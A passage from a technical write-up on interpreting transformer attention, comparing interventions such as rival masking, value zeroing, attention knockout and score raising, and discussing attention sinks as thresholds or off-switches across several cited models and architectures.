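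Zeroing that value left the network's mean squared error at 0.019, but masking the token raised it to 0.144. Since the sink's content made no difference, the increase came from the surviving keys, whose weights grow about 141-fold when a key with 99.29% of the attention is masked. Fesser and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained vision transformers, where zeroing the value of a near-empty sink changed the final image representations little and removing attention to it disrupted them much more.

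### Controls

Value zeroing is the most useful comparison for rival masking. Both edits remove the rival's content, but only masking redistributes its attention weight to the other keys. At the head's output, the two edits therefore differ by A_R·v̄_rest, the contribution of the redistributed attention. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so the difference between the edits' effects on the model's final output is at best a rough estimate of that contribution's effect.

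Rescaling the masked head's output can show whether the effect of masking comes from the output's size. Multiplying the output by 1 − A_R cancels the growth of the surviving weights, but this gives the same result as value zeroing, so it adds no second check. Restoring the output's original length doesn't help with an empty sink, because it just restores the original output. A better option is to rescale the output to the length it has at other queries, where the same head attends to ordinary words. If the effect of masking disappears at that length, an unusually large output was probably responsible.

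Even an output of normal size could disturb the model regardless of its content. To test for this, the analyst can run the model twice with the rival masked. In one run, the studied token's value vector is replaced with an unrelated token's, scaled to the same length. The attention weights are the same in both runs. If the answer improves only with the token's own value vector, the improvement depends on what the token contains.

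The analyst can also mask a different key with the same weight as the suspected rival. Both edits multiply the studied token's weight by the same factor, 1/(1 − A_R), because that factor depends only on the weight removed. If they also have the same effect on the output, the suspected rival's own content probably matters little. This comparison is impossible when the rival holds more than half the attention, because no other key or group of keys can match its weight. For a dominant sink, the analyst would need another query at which the head gives a content word a similar share.

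### Masking and value zeroing in a robot policy

Zheng and colleagues compared these edits in a π0.5 policy that controlled a simulated robot in kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing a fridge. The policy's input begins with a marker that has the usual features of a sink. In the second layer, for example, the marker received 78% of the attention on average, and its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for words.

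The table gives the results of three edits to the opening marker. Score masking removes the marker's key and renormalises the row of attention weights. Value zeroing keeps the attention weights but replaces the marker's value with zeros. Value replacement also keeps the weights but inserts a value recorded from a different observation. The change in planned actions is the typical difference from the unedited plan across 15 starting situations.

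| Edit | Median change in planned actions | Successes in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Score masking | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value replacement | 0.003 | 107 |

Masking changed the planned actions much less than zeroing did, even though it removes the same value and also redirects the attention. To check whether the remaining keys made up for the lost contribution, Zheng and colleagues calculated each edit's immediate effect on the attention output, holding the queries, keys and values at their original settings. The average size of the change was 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for zeroing, so the remaining keys did not restore what masking had removed.

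Masking can have a larger immediate effect than zeroing because zeroing only subtracts the marker's contribution, while masking also enlarges the contributions of all other keys. The averages leave out queries at which some head gave the marker more than 99.99% of its attention, because renormalising was numerically unstable there. This excluded 2.8% of queries overall but about half of those in the second layer.

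It is still unclear why the larger immediate change led to a smaller final one. The replacement result suggests that the marker's value serves as an offset that later layers depend on and that barely varies between situations. The surviving keys might restore the part of this offset that affects the actions while adding other changes that have little effect on later layers. Measurements of overall size cannot test this idea, but they do show that the size of a change at one head is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

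Zeroing the marker's value raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4). In a second run on the same tasks, the gain was 6.0 points (0.2 to 11.8), from 114 to 129 successes, and halving the value gave nearly as much, 5.6 points. Masking raised the rate by 3.6 points, but the interval (−1.5 to 8.7) includes zero.

Zheng and colleagues have no explanation for the gain and claim it only for this version of the policy. When they ran the unedited policy twice, 27 of the 250 attempts had different outcomes, so they compared edits only within a run. Value zeroing improved performance more than masking did, without moving any attention in the edited head. An improvement after masking a sink therefore may not come from the attention that another token gains, and a masking result needs to be compared with value zeroing before it counts as evidence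 about the ignored token.

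## Blocking attention to the ignored token

Blocking attention to a token is the opposite of rival masking, because it removes the token and leaves its competitors in place. If the model's answer changes, the answer depended on the blocked link. When a token has near-zero weight, blocking it in a single head changes almost nothing, whatever the reason for the low weight, so the edit is a poor test of whether that head had any use for the token. It works much better for testing whether the model uses the token somewhere else.

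### How attention knockout works

This edit is usually called attention knockout. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They picked a query position, usually the last token, where the model predicts the next word, and a set of keys, such as the tokens of "Beats Music". In every head of several consecutive layers, they set the scores between that query and those keys to minus infinity before the softmax, then measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. Repeating this for different groups of layers shows in which layers the answer depends on the query's attention to those keys.

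They blocked attention in 9 of the 48 layers at a time in a large GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 layers in GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model had answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

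Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once because information can still move between two tokens through other layers when only one layer is blocked. If information about the subject reaches the last token in layer 20, blocking the link in layer 21 does not remove it. A wider window of blocked layers reduces this problem, but the information can still reach the last token indirectly, through a third token.

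### Why knockout in one head cannot separate the diagnoses

The size of the edit follows from the attention formula. Masking key j removes its contribution a_j·v_j from the head's output o and, as in rival masking, divides the rest by 1 − a_j:

o′ = (o − a_j·v_j) / (1 − a_j)

Subtracting o from both sides gives the change:

o′ − o = a_j / (1 − a_j) · (o − v_j)

At a weight of 0.0025, the factor in front is 0.0025/0.9975, so the head's output moves by about 0.25% of its distance from the token's value vector. If no value vector is longer than L, the change is at most 2·a_j·L, which is 0.005·L here.

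The token's score enters the formula only through its weight, which is the same in row A (rival dominance) and row B (mismatch). Knockout in this head should therefore have almost no effect under either diagnosis, so a null result cannot distinguish them.

The rows do differ if the analyst measures the change relative to the head's own output. If the sink's value vector is zero, blocking the token removes most of the head's small output in row A but hardly any in row B. However, this only repeats the comparison of weights from rival masking. The absolute size of the change usually matters more to later layers, because the model adds the head's output to a much larger vector.

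The 0.25% limit also applies only to blocking one token at a time. For a set of keys with combined weight A, the factor becomes A/(1 − A), and their weighted mean value replaces v_j. If a passage has 100 tokens with a weight of 0.0025 each, it receives a quarter of the attention, and blocking all of it moves the output by a third of its distance from the passage's mean value. A head can therefore depend heavily on a passage even when each token in it gets almost no attention.

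### Why blocking many heads changes the question

Researchers usually block a link in all heads of several layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) does this in Laya, a 421-million-parameter network that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya computes the option's score at a marker token in front of it. The researchers moved every name onto another option's description. On 66.9% of 320 questions, a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned then chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description.

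Blocking each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (of 28, counting from 0) lowered this rate to 16.2%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

As controls, Khan and colleagues blocked other links in windows of the same size. They cut the markers off from the question, the text and the other options, and cut names and descriptions off from each other. None of these edits changed the rate by more than 5.9 points in any window. But cutting the markers off from the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate from 75.0% to 90.6% on the half of the sample not used to select heads and layers. General damage from masking would not easily explain why blocking one link lowered the rate, blocking another raised it and blocking the rest changed it little.

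Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, made a similar pair of opposite edits to image patches, and measured the effects with a separate classifier at each layer instead of using the model's answer. In images where the model had confused a ceiling with the sky, hiding the "sky" patches from the other patches helped later layers correct the mistake sooner, while hiding the "ceiling" patches made the labelling worse. Measuring at every layer can detect an effect that later layers cancel. However, Wu and colleagues chose images with known confusions, so their results don't show how common the effect is.

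These experiments test whether a model depends on a direct link between two positions in a given range of layers, not why one head gives a token almost no weight. Laya has 16 heads per layer, so a four-layer window covers 64 heads, and a large effect may come entirely from heads other than the one under study. Later heads also compute new scores, as they do when rivals are masked in many layers.

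Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, the most of any single layer. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 together lowered the rate by 50.7 points. Khan and colleagues concluded that several layers read the name redundantly.

They also replaced each head's output with its average and found no correlation between the effect and the share of attention the head gave to the name (Spearman 0.01 across 448 heads). This doesn't contradict the formula above, because replacing a head's output removes everything the head contributes, including what it takes from other tokens and what it does at other positions. Testing the formula would require blocking only the link to the name, one head at a time.

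A link can also work even when blocking it has little effect. In a version of Laya trained with randomised names, the rate was only 11.2%, and blocking the name link at the most effective four layers lowered it to 4.7%. Blocking the descriptions instead raised the rate to between 56% and 58% in the two models trained this way. The markers could still get information from the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

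### When the token matters by another route

A token can have almost no direct influence on the final position and still change the answer. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL questions about one picture and added five irrelevant pictures. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without the extra pictures, and 4,118 that it answered correctly either way. They blocked different attention links and counted how many errors this fixed and how many correct answers became wrong.

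| Link blocked | Errors repaired, layers 9–17 | Correct answers lost, layers 9–17 | Errors repaired, all 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token to irrelevant pictures | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| All text after the pictures to irrelevant pictures | 47% | 5% | 57% |
| All other positions to irrelevant pictures | 56% | 5% | 76% |
| Every picture to everything before it | 10% | 57% | 12% |

The second row shows that the question and the other text after the images take in content from the irrelevant pictures. The last token, where the model produces its answer, then attends to that text. It gives only about 5% of its attention directly to all six pictures together, so the irrelevant ones look ignored from that position, and blocking the direct link seems to confirm it even though their content still arrives through the text.

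Each of the first three edits includes all the links blocked by the one before it, so the jump from 3% to 47% must come from the added text positions. The count of lost answers is also an important control. Judged by the 10% alone, blocking each picture from everything before it would have looked mildly helpful because it repaired some errors, but it also broke more than half of the previously correct answers.

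Blocking attention from every other position to the irrelevant pictures in all layers still left 24% of the errors. The pictures' content could no longer reach the answer, but they still took up positions in the sequence, and the masks created unusual gaps in the attention. Either could account for some of the remaining errors.

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar relay in models given a picture and a text that support different answers, plus an instruction to use one of them. They blocked attention links in all heads of three layers at a time. Blocking the links from the picture or text to the generated tokens made little difference, but blocking those to the instruction strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct source. Blocking the links to a nearby instruction about the output format had minimal effect, so the first instruction's position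 near the answer doesn't explain the result.

The null result is even starker in Laya. Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from attending to the text under discussion in all 28 layers, and accuracy on the unaltered questions stayed at 90.3%. The answers depend on that text, so its information must reach the markers another way. It could pass through other tokens, or through two further attention layers above the 28, which the knockout did not block.

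It therefore makes sense to start with the broadest edit, which stops every later position from attending to the token in any layer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably does not need the token in this prompt, though another token may supply the same information. If the answer changes, the analyst can restore attention to the token in stages to find the path by which it affects the answer.

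Patching is another way to measure a token's importance. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 (finitely many points with rational coordinates) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The model reads 128 numbers computed from the curve, and a special summary token collects the information used for the prediction. To patch a position, Konda copied its internal vector from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, then measured how far the prediction moved towards rank 0.

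Across 200 pairs of curves, patching position 31 had the largest average effect, 0.034 of the full difference between the two runs. In the only head whose weights Konda lists, the summary token gave less than 0.01 of its attention to position 31. It gave 0.101 to position 11, but patching that position had an effect below 0.01.

Konda concludes that attention weights do not reliably match causal effects in this model. The evidence for position 31 supports the narrower conclusion that a token can be important despite a low weight in one head. Any of the model's seven other heads may attend to position 31. Patching also replaces the token's key as well as its value, so the token's weight may rise during the test. Position 11 supports Konda's conclusion more strongly, because it is one of the two most attended positions across all layers but has little effect. Neither result explains why the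 head gave position 31 so little weight.

### Raising the token's score

Since blocking an ignored token changes so little, an analyst can try the reverse and make the head attend to it. This means adding a constant δ to the token's score at one query, before the softmax, and letting the model run on. The constant raises the log-odds of the token's weight by exactly δ, so reaching a chosen weight w takes

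δ = log( w / (1 − w) ) − log( a_j / (1 − a_j) )

Raising a token's attention weight from 0.0025 to 0.1 requires adding 3.8 to its score before the softmax. Raising it to 0.5 requires adding 6.0, and raising it to 0.9 requires 8.2. At 0.5, the token's value vector gets half the weight in the head's output. If an answer that appears only at this token then becomes more likely, and the controls below rule out a side effect, the token holds information that the model could have used through this head.

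The test cannot show why the head ignored the token, because rows A and B give nearly the same results. When the token has a weight of one half, the rows differ only slightly, in the part of the head's output that comes from other tokens. The sink receives almost all of the remaining weight in row A and about three quarters of it in row B. Finding out why the score was low requires changing the query and the key separately.

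If raising the token's score in this head doesn't change the output, the token's value vector in this head may contain nothing relevant, later layers may not use it, or the same information may already arrive by another route. If a broad knockout, which blocks attention to the token everywhere, does change the answer, the model is probably already using the token elsewhere.

Raising the score also takes attention away from other tokens and can make a head that was outputting almost nothing produce a large output, as masking an empty sink can. As a control, the analyst can raise an unrelated token to the same weight. In row A, this takes 12.0 units for an ordinary key instead of 6.0 because it starts from a lower score, so adding 6.0 to both tokens would be an unfair comparison.

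The analyst should choose the target weight before looking at the output, because a search that rewards large effects can give misleading results. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a method that learns which part of an internal vector to copy from one run into another. When training rewarded larger output changes, copying the learned part often changed the output more than copying the whole vector did. Within the network, most of the excess arose through changes in attention. Raising a token's score until the output changes could likewise produce an effect that is poor evidence of how the model normally works.

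Kamath and colleagues ran a related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found heads that attend to an option when its tokens carry a "correct answer" feature. They weakened this feature in the correct option's keys and added it to a wrong option's keys, which changed the model's answer. The wrong option gained attention both because its own score rose and because its strongest rival's fell, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of raising one score.

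Amplifying whole heads is a less specific alternative. Zhang and colleagues amplified a small set of heads in cases where the model had used the wrong source, and corrected up to about 60% of these failures. This suggests that those heads can help the model choose the right source, but not that any particular token had received too little attention.

### Compensation by other heads

After a knockout, later heads compute new scores, and one of them may attend to a token it previously ignored. If that head passes on the missing information, the answer stays the same and the blocked link looks unimportant.

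Kamath and colleagues suspected this kind of compensation in a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". Claude normally continues with "Sally". When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key of "Sally" in selected heads, the model began to predict common aunt names instead. But they had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. This is consistent with later heads compensating, though the researchers left a detailed study for future work.

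To freeze attention in this way, the analyst first runs the unedited model and saves the attention weights of every head that the edit will not touch. The second run blocks the chosen link and uses the saved weights for the other heads. Their value vectors can still change, so the effects of the edit continue through the network, but no head can shift attention to another token to compensate.

If a knockout lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.2 when attention in later heads can change, and by 1.0 when it is frozen, then changes in attention offset 0.8 of the 1.0 drop. Tanyel and Ayvaz make the same comparison for their interventions, and count as "through attention" the part of an effect that disappears when they freeze every later attention pattern.

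Compensation by later heads is unlikely to explain a null result in the single head with a weight of 0.0025, because such a small edit barely changes their input. Compensation matters more in broad knockouts, which may block heads that attend strongly to the token. Later heads could also counteract an increase in the token's score.

Freezing later attention can also hide damage, because some information has its effect by changing where later heads look. In the Aunt Sally prompt, earlier heads copy the information that an "Aunt" came before onto the "Sally" token, and later heads use it to find the name. If the analyst blocked the earlier step and froze all later attention, the later heads would keep attending to "Sally" as if the information had arrived, and the block would look less harmful than it is. Running the test with and without freezing shows how much later changes in attention matter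 overall, but it doesn't separate compensation from damage that spreads through attention. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers can also still compensate when attention is frozen, so the measured effect could be small even if the link normally carries useful information.

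## Whether an attention sink suppresses a token or signals that nothing matched

A head may use its sink as a threshold that a real match has to beat. In row A the sink scores 12, so for such a head a token that scores 6 is not a match. Under the tests so far, the sink counts as a rival because masking it gives the token 80% of the attention. But for this head, masking removes the threshold, so the 80% does not show that the sink was suppressing the token.

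Both readings fit the same numbers, because the token's weight is a product:

a_j = (1 − a_sink) · p_j

Here p_j is the token's share of the attention the sink leaves. In row A, the sink leaves 0.0031 and the token gets 0.80 of that. If the sink's value vector is zero, the factor 1 − a_sink also scales the head's whole output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the sink this way, as an implicit gate on the head.

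The gate is half open when the log-sum-exp of all the other keys' scores equals the sink's score. In row A that log-sum-exp is 6.2, so the gate is nearly shut, and a single key would need a score of about 12 to open it halfway. About 162,755 ordinary keys with scores of 0 would also open it halfway, even though none of them matches, so a fixed threshold becomes less reliable in very long prompts. Barbero and colleagues expect the sharp pattern of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B to eventually disperse in this way as the context grows.

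### Comparing two prompts

To tell the two readings apart, the analyst needs a second prompt on which the same head does attend to the token. If the sink is a fixed threshold, the token's lead over the ordinary keys should be larger on the second prompt, and the sink's lead over them should be about the same. If the sink was suppressing a good match, the sink's lead should be smaller on the second prompt, and the token's lead should be about the same.

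| Second prompt compared with row A | Token's lead | Sink's lead | Token's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 12 | 0.0025 |
| Token rises | 16 | 12 | 0.98 |
| Sink falls | 6 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Both move | 10 | 6 | 0.98 |

In every case in this table where attention returns, the token's score goes from 6 below the sink's to 4 above it. The analyst can't tell from this gap which of the two moved, and so has to measure both against the ordinary keys.

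Comparing raw scores between the prompts can give the wrong answer, because only gaps within a row are comparable. Suppose the token scores 6, the sink 12 and the ordinary keys 0 on the first prompt, and the token scores 16, the sink 12 and the ordinary keys 10 on the second. The token leads the ordinary keys by 6 on both prompts, while the sink's lead over them falls from 12 to 2. Someone comparing only raw scores would conclude that the token had risen by 10 and the sink had not changed.

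A change in the query's length can't explain a reversal either, because it leaves the order of the keys unchanged.

The two prompts should differ as little as possible, ideally by a few words that leave the token, its distance from the query and most of the ordinary keys unchanged. Heads that switch between clear states are good candidates for this comparison. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes earlier work on a head in Llama 2 7B that shows varied attention patterns on source code but concentrates its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text. The attention maps alone don't show whether the sink's score or the other keys' scores change between the two kinds of text.

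A fall in the sink's lead raises attention to every other key at once, so it isn't evidence about the studied token in particular. If the token leads the ordinary keys by 6 on both prompts, it matched both queries, and "rival dominance" is the right description. If it has no lead on either prompt, the head was off for the first query, and the token gets no more than an ordinary share of attention when the head comes on.

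### A task that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

Ran-Milo studied a task in which a head has to be off most of the time. Each sequence starts with a fixed marker, and one later token carries a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker. It must output zero everywhere else.

Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer softmax model can do this accurately only with a sink. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level below which every such model, with probability at least 1 − δ, gives the marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position.

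The proof is by contradiction. The weights add up to 1, so any attention that does not go to the marker goes to content tokens. The output must still be close to zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be close to zero too. But then the model can't output their average at the trigger, because two sequences that need different averages would produce nearly the same output.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) gives a more exact result for a trigger task. Once the worst-case error is small enough, the attention outside the sink at a non-trigger position is at most a constant times that error.

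In Ran-Milo's experiments with 16-token sequences, a trained one-layer model put nearly all its attention on the marker at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test sequences. A second model used ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to sum to 1. It reached similar accuracy with almost no attention on the marker. Ran-Milo also proved that a ReLU model can solve the task exactly without any attention on the marker, by giving every key a weight of zero when the head should be off.

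The experiment is strong evidence that heads can need a sink as an off state, and that the softmax creates this need. It doesn't show that every sink in a language model has this role. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the marker.

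The task also shows why a fall in the sink's lead does not by itself prove suppression. At the trigger, an accurate model weights all the content tokens equally, so none leads the others. The head becomes active because the sink drops relative to all of them. Ran-Milo expects the analysis to extend to heads that must retrieve one particular token, which is closer to the case in row A, but leaves the formal proof to later work.

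A result from existing language models points the same way. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that moving a head's attention from the sink to the last 64 keys, spread evenly, did more harm than silencing the head at the layers tested. Evidently, most of the moved attention landed on tokens that weren't useful to the head. But an even spread gives each token only 1/64 of that attention, so the result can't rule out that the sink was suppressing one good match.

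### How steady the threshold is

A threshold should not depend much on the words in the prompt. Ran-Milo and colleagues looked for the source of the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 inputs of 40 tokens from film reviews, maths problems and code. GPT-2 adds a learned vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a key adds the same amount to that key's score for every query in the prompt. This amount differs from key to key, so it does not cancel in the softmax as the key bias's contribution does.

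This contribution is far larger for the first position than for the others. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with a few very large entries, and the query bias, combined with the key matrix, is largest in those same entries.

The researchers then changed parts of the model and measured the average weight on the first position, which is normally 0.563. Erasing the first token's word vector left it at 0.561, so it hardly matters which word comes first. Giving position 1 the encoding of position 2 cut the weight to 0.017. Zeroing the three columns of the key matrix that read the large numbers reduced it to 0.367, while zeroing three random columns had no effect.

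Removing the query bias reduced the sink's weight to 0.251, or 45% of normal. Much of the sink's score in GPT-2 is therefore the same for every query, as expected under the threshold reading. But other terms evidently raise the score too, and some of them may vary with the query. The sink's lead over ordinary keys also depends on their scores, which change with the text. The drop to 45% can't be converted into a drop in score, because it compares weights averaged over many heads.

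Many newer models have no query bias and still have sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it acts like a bias. *SinkRouter* (2026) also found short keys at the opening marker, and suggests that a query can move towards the marker's direction when little information is needed from the context. If so, the sink's lead changes from query to query, and the analyst has to measure it on both prompts instead of assuming a fixed threshold. Finding out what turns the query in that direction would require upstream tracing.

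### Whether the sink is really empty

The sink can signal "nothing matched" only if attending to it leaves the token's vector almost unchanged. Fesser and colleagues show how small its value must be. If a sink has a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output is no longer than δ and no value vector is longer than V, then the length of the sink's value is at most

(δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)

A head with the weights of row A can output exactly zero only if the sink's value vector is at most about 0.3% as long as the longest value vector.

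Some sinks fail this check because they carry information. In DINOv2-G, an image model, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks whose value vectors were less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. A second group, which they call *broadcast* sinks, appeared mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and added nearly the same vector to every position. A head that attends to a broadcast sink receives information from it, so a low weight on another token doesn't mean that the head is inactive.

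A sink with a short value vector can still affect the model's output. In the robot policy that Zheng and colleagues studied, zeroing the marker's short value vector changed the robot's actions. Measuring the vector's length is a quick first check, but zeroing it shows whether the model depends on it.

In the apostrophe head, Barbero and colleagues found the shortest value vector at the opening marker and the longest at the apostrophe. This fits a head that does almost nothing by default and makes a large change when its trigger appears.

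The researchers explain such sinks as protection against *over-mixing*. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to an empty sink adds almost nothing to this blend. In Gemma 7B, the researchers replaced one word in a prompt ("greatest" with "best", for example) and tracked the effect through the layers. The replacement changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the prompt had no opening marker.

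If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the opening marker at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but sinks became common with longer texts.

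The idea that sinks limit mixing helps explain why training produces them, but it doesn't establish whether a particular sink suppresses a token or signals that nothing matched. To limit mixing, a sink may also have to score higher than partial matches, some of which could have been useful.

### What repairing heads in BLOOM showed

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) instead treats sink heads as damaged. It classed 242 of the 384 heads in the language model BLOOM-1b7 as healthy because they gave the first token no more than half their attention and met the study's other criteria. Another 136 gave it between 50% and 95%, three gave it more, and three had unusually narrow attention. Most heads gave the first token either almost no attention or more than 80%, so few were near the 50% cut-off.

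A split like this doesn't show that the sink heads are broken, because Schallon averaged each head's attention over all the queries in a diagnostic prompt. A head that responds only to a rare trigger, like the apostrophe head, would look collapsed on most prompts.

To repair heads, Schallon replaced their query, key and value matrices with random numbers, set their outputs to zero and trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 heads counted as healthy. Training without the random restart had recovered none after 15 passes through the data.

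Perplexity on the training text improved from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 other prompts it worsened from 21.45 to 28.76. Schallon attributes the worsening to the unusual training text. Repairing the main group of heads with ordinary web text improved perplexity on unseen web text from 32.42 to 29.30, but perplexity on the 12 prompts still worsened, to 29.59.

These results can't show that the sinks had been suppressing matches. The repair replaced the queries and keys, so the new heads respond to different things than the old ones did. Restarting healthy heads also helped. When Schallon added 18 heads to the repair, 14 of them healthy, perplexity on the training text briefly reached 12.70. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from retraining heads on that text, whether or not they had a sink. A better test of suppression would keep the old queries and keys and compare their scores on two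 prompts.

The study's own numbers also conflict with Schallon's explanation that the steepest of BLOOM's ALiBi distance penalties cause the sinks. The affected heads are mostly numbers 9 to 15 in each layer, which have the weakest penalties. At a distance of 100 tokens, ALiBi subtracts 0.39 from the attention score in head 15 and 70.7 in head 0. More likely, the sinks appear in the later heads because only heads with weak penalties can give the first token a high score from far away.

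*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares heads in models that answer questions about images. Heads that gave more attention to sinks gave less to the part of the image that held the answer. The paper argues that the fixed total of attention does not make this inevitable, because a head with 80% of its attention on sinks could still give that part 50 times an even share. Instead, some heads seem to attend to sinks and others to the answer. This makes crowding-out less likely as a general explanation, but the evidence comes from comparing different heads, while the diagnosis concerns one head on different prompts.

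### Models with another way to switch off a head

Some newer designs give a head an off state that needs no sink token. The gpt-oss models do it with the extra term in their softmax denominator, e^b:

a_j = e^(s_j) / ( e^b + Σ_k e^(s_k) )

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* describes this term as an extra key that no token occupies, with a value fixed at zero. Its score b is the same for every query and prompt, so it acts as a fixed threshold by construction. It also gives raw scores a fixed reference point. If b is 12, and on a second prompt the token rises from 6 to 16 and the ordinary keys from 0 to 10, the analyst can see that every key rose by 10 relative to the threshold. In an ordinary softmax, the same weights could also come from the sink's score falling by 10 while the other scores stayed the same.

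ReLU attention removes competition between keys. In Ran-Milo's version, a key's weight is its score, or zero if the score is negative, divided by the number of visible tokens other than the first. In row A the token would get 6/99, or 0.06, whatever the sink's score. A weight of exactly zero means the token's own score is zero or below. The division still lowers every weight in a long prompt, so the same score would give only 0.00006 among 100,000 tokens. Sigmoid attention without a normalising step also calculates each weight from that key's score alone, so a low weight points to a low score.

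Softpick, the design of Zuhri and colleagues, keeps some competition:

a_j = max(e^(s_j) − 1, 0) / Σ_k |e^(s_k) − 1|

A key gets exactly zero attention, apart from rounding, if its score is zero or below. That makes row B easy to recognise, since the token with a score of 0 would get no attention. But a small positive weight remains ambiguous. With row A's scores, the token would still get 0.0025, because a sink with a score of 12 would take nearly all the attention.

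Softpick can also dilute a token's weight, because each key with a negative score adds as much as 1 to the denominator. A token with a score of 6 among 162,850 keys with scores of −5 would again get a weight of 0.0025. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that this effect weakens retrieval from long texts.

They compared several designs by training a 340-million-parameter model with each for 10,000 steps. A head counts as having a sink here if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

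| Design | Heads with a first-token sink | Weights of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 34.9% | 0.2% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 16.4% | 0.1% |
| Learned term, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 0.05% |
| Zero for negative scores, other weights add up to 1 | 25.6% | 60.7% |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 92.7% |

The design that allows zero weights but makes the rest add up to 1 kept most of its sinks, which supports Ran-Milo's conclusion that the fixed total creates the need for them. The model with the learned term kept some first-token sinks, so an analyst working on such a model has to check both the term and the first token. The runs were too short to compare the models' performance. In longer training, Softpick matched the softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where 21% of its heads produced almost no output on at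 least 95% of tokens.

Zuhri and colleagues also point to a head position that had a strong sink in the softmax model. In the Softpick model, the head in that position gave no attention to any token in one text but attended to a few specific tokens in two others. This head seems to apply a threshold. But the two models were trained separately, so heads in the same position may have different roles.

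Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged and scales down the head's output afterwards. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15-billion-parameter models with different gates, which multiply their inputs by learned factors, usually between 0 and 1. They measured the average share of attention on the first token.

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
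|---|---|
| None | 0.467 |
| On each head's output, one factor per dimension | 0.048 |
| On each head's output, one factor per head | 0.073 |
| On the output, same factors for all heads | 0.301 |
| On the values | 0.297 |
| On the output, same factors for every input | 0.364 |
| On the output, factors only between 0.5 and 1 | 0.451 |

The sink nearly disappeared when each head had its own output gate that depended on the current token and could close almost fully. When the gate always let at least half the output through, the sink stayed almost as strong as before. This is the most direct evidence that sinks in large language models mainly serve to switch heads off, since they largely disappeared once the gate could do this instead.

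Qiu and colleagues write that a gate on the values does not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of more than a third. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* found that a gate calculated from each value alone leaves the sink in place, while a mechanism that depends on the query removes it.

In a gated model, a near-zero weight is less likely to come from a sink, but the weight no longer shows how much the token contributes. A token with 80% of the attention contributes almost nothing if the gate is at 0.003, about the same as in row A. The analyst therefore has to compare both the scores and the gate values on the two prompts.

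## Tracing what lowered the score or raised its rivals

Comparing two prompts shows which score changed but not why. A head computes its scores from vectors that earlier layers have built. A token may score low because its key lacks a feature the head responds to, or because something in the query counts against it. A rival's high score can likewise come from its key or from the query. To find the cause, the analyst has to trace the score back to the parts of the model that produced it.

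### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A score is linear in the query and linear in the key, so it splits exactly into smaller pieces. If the vector at the query's position is a sum of parts f_m, and the vector at the key's position is a sum of parts g_n, then

s = (1/√d) Σ_m Σ_n f_mᵀ W g_n

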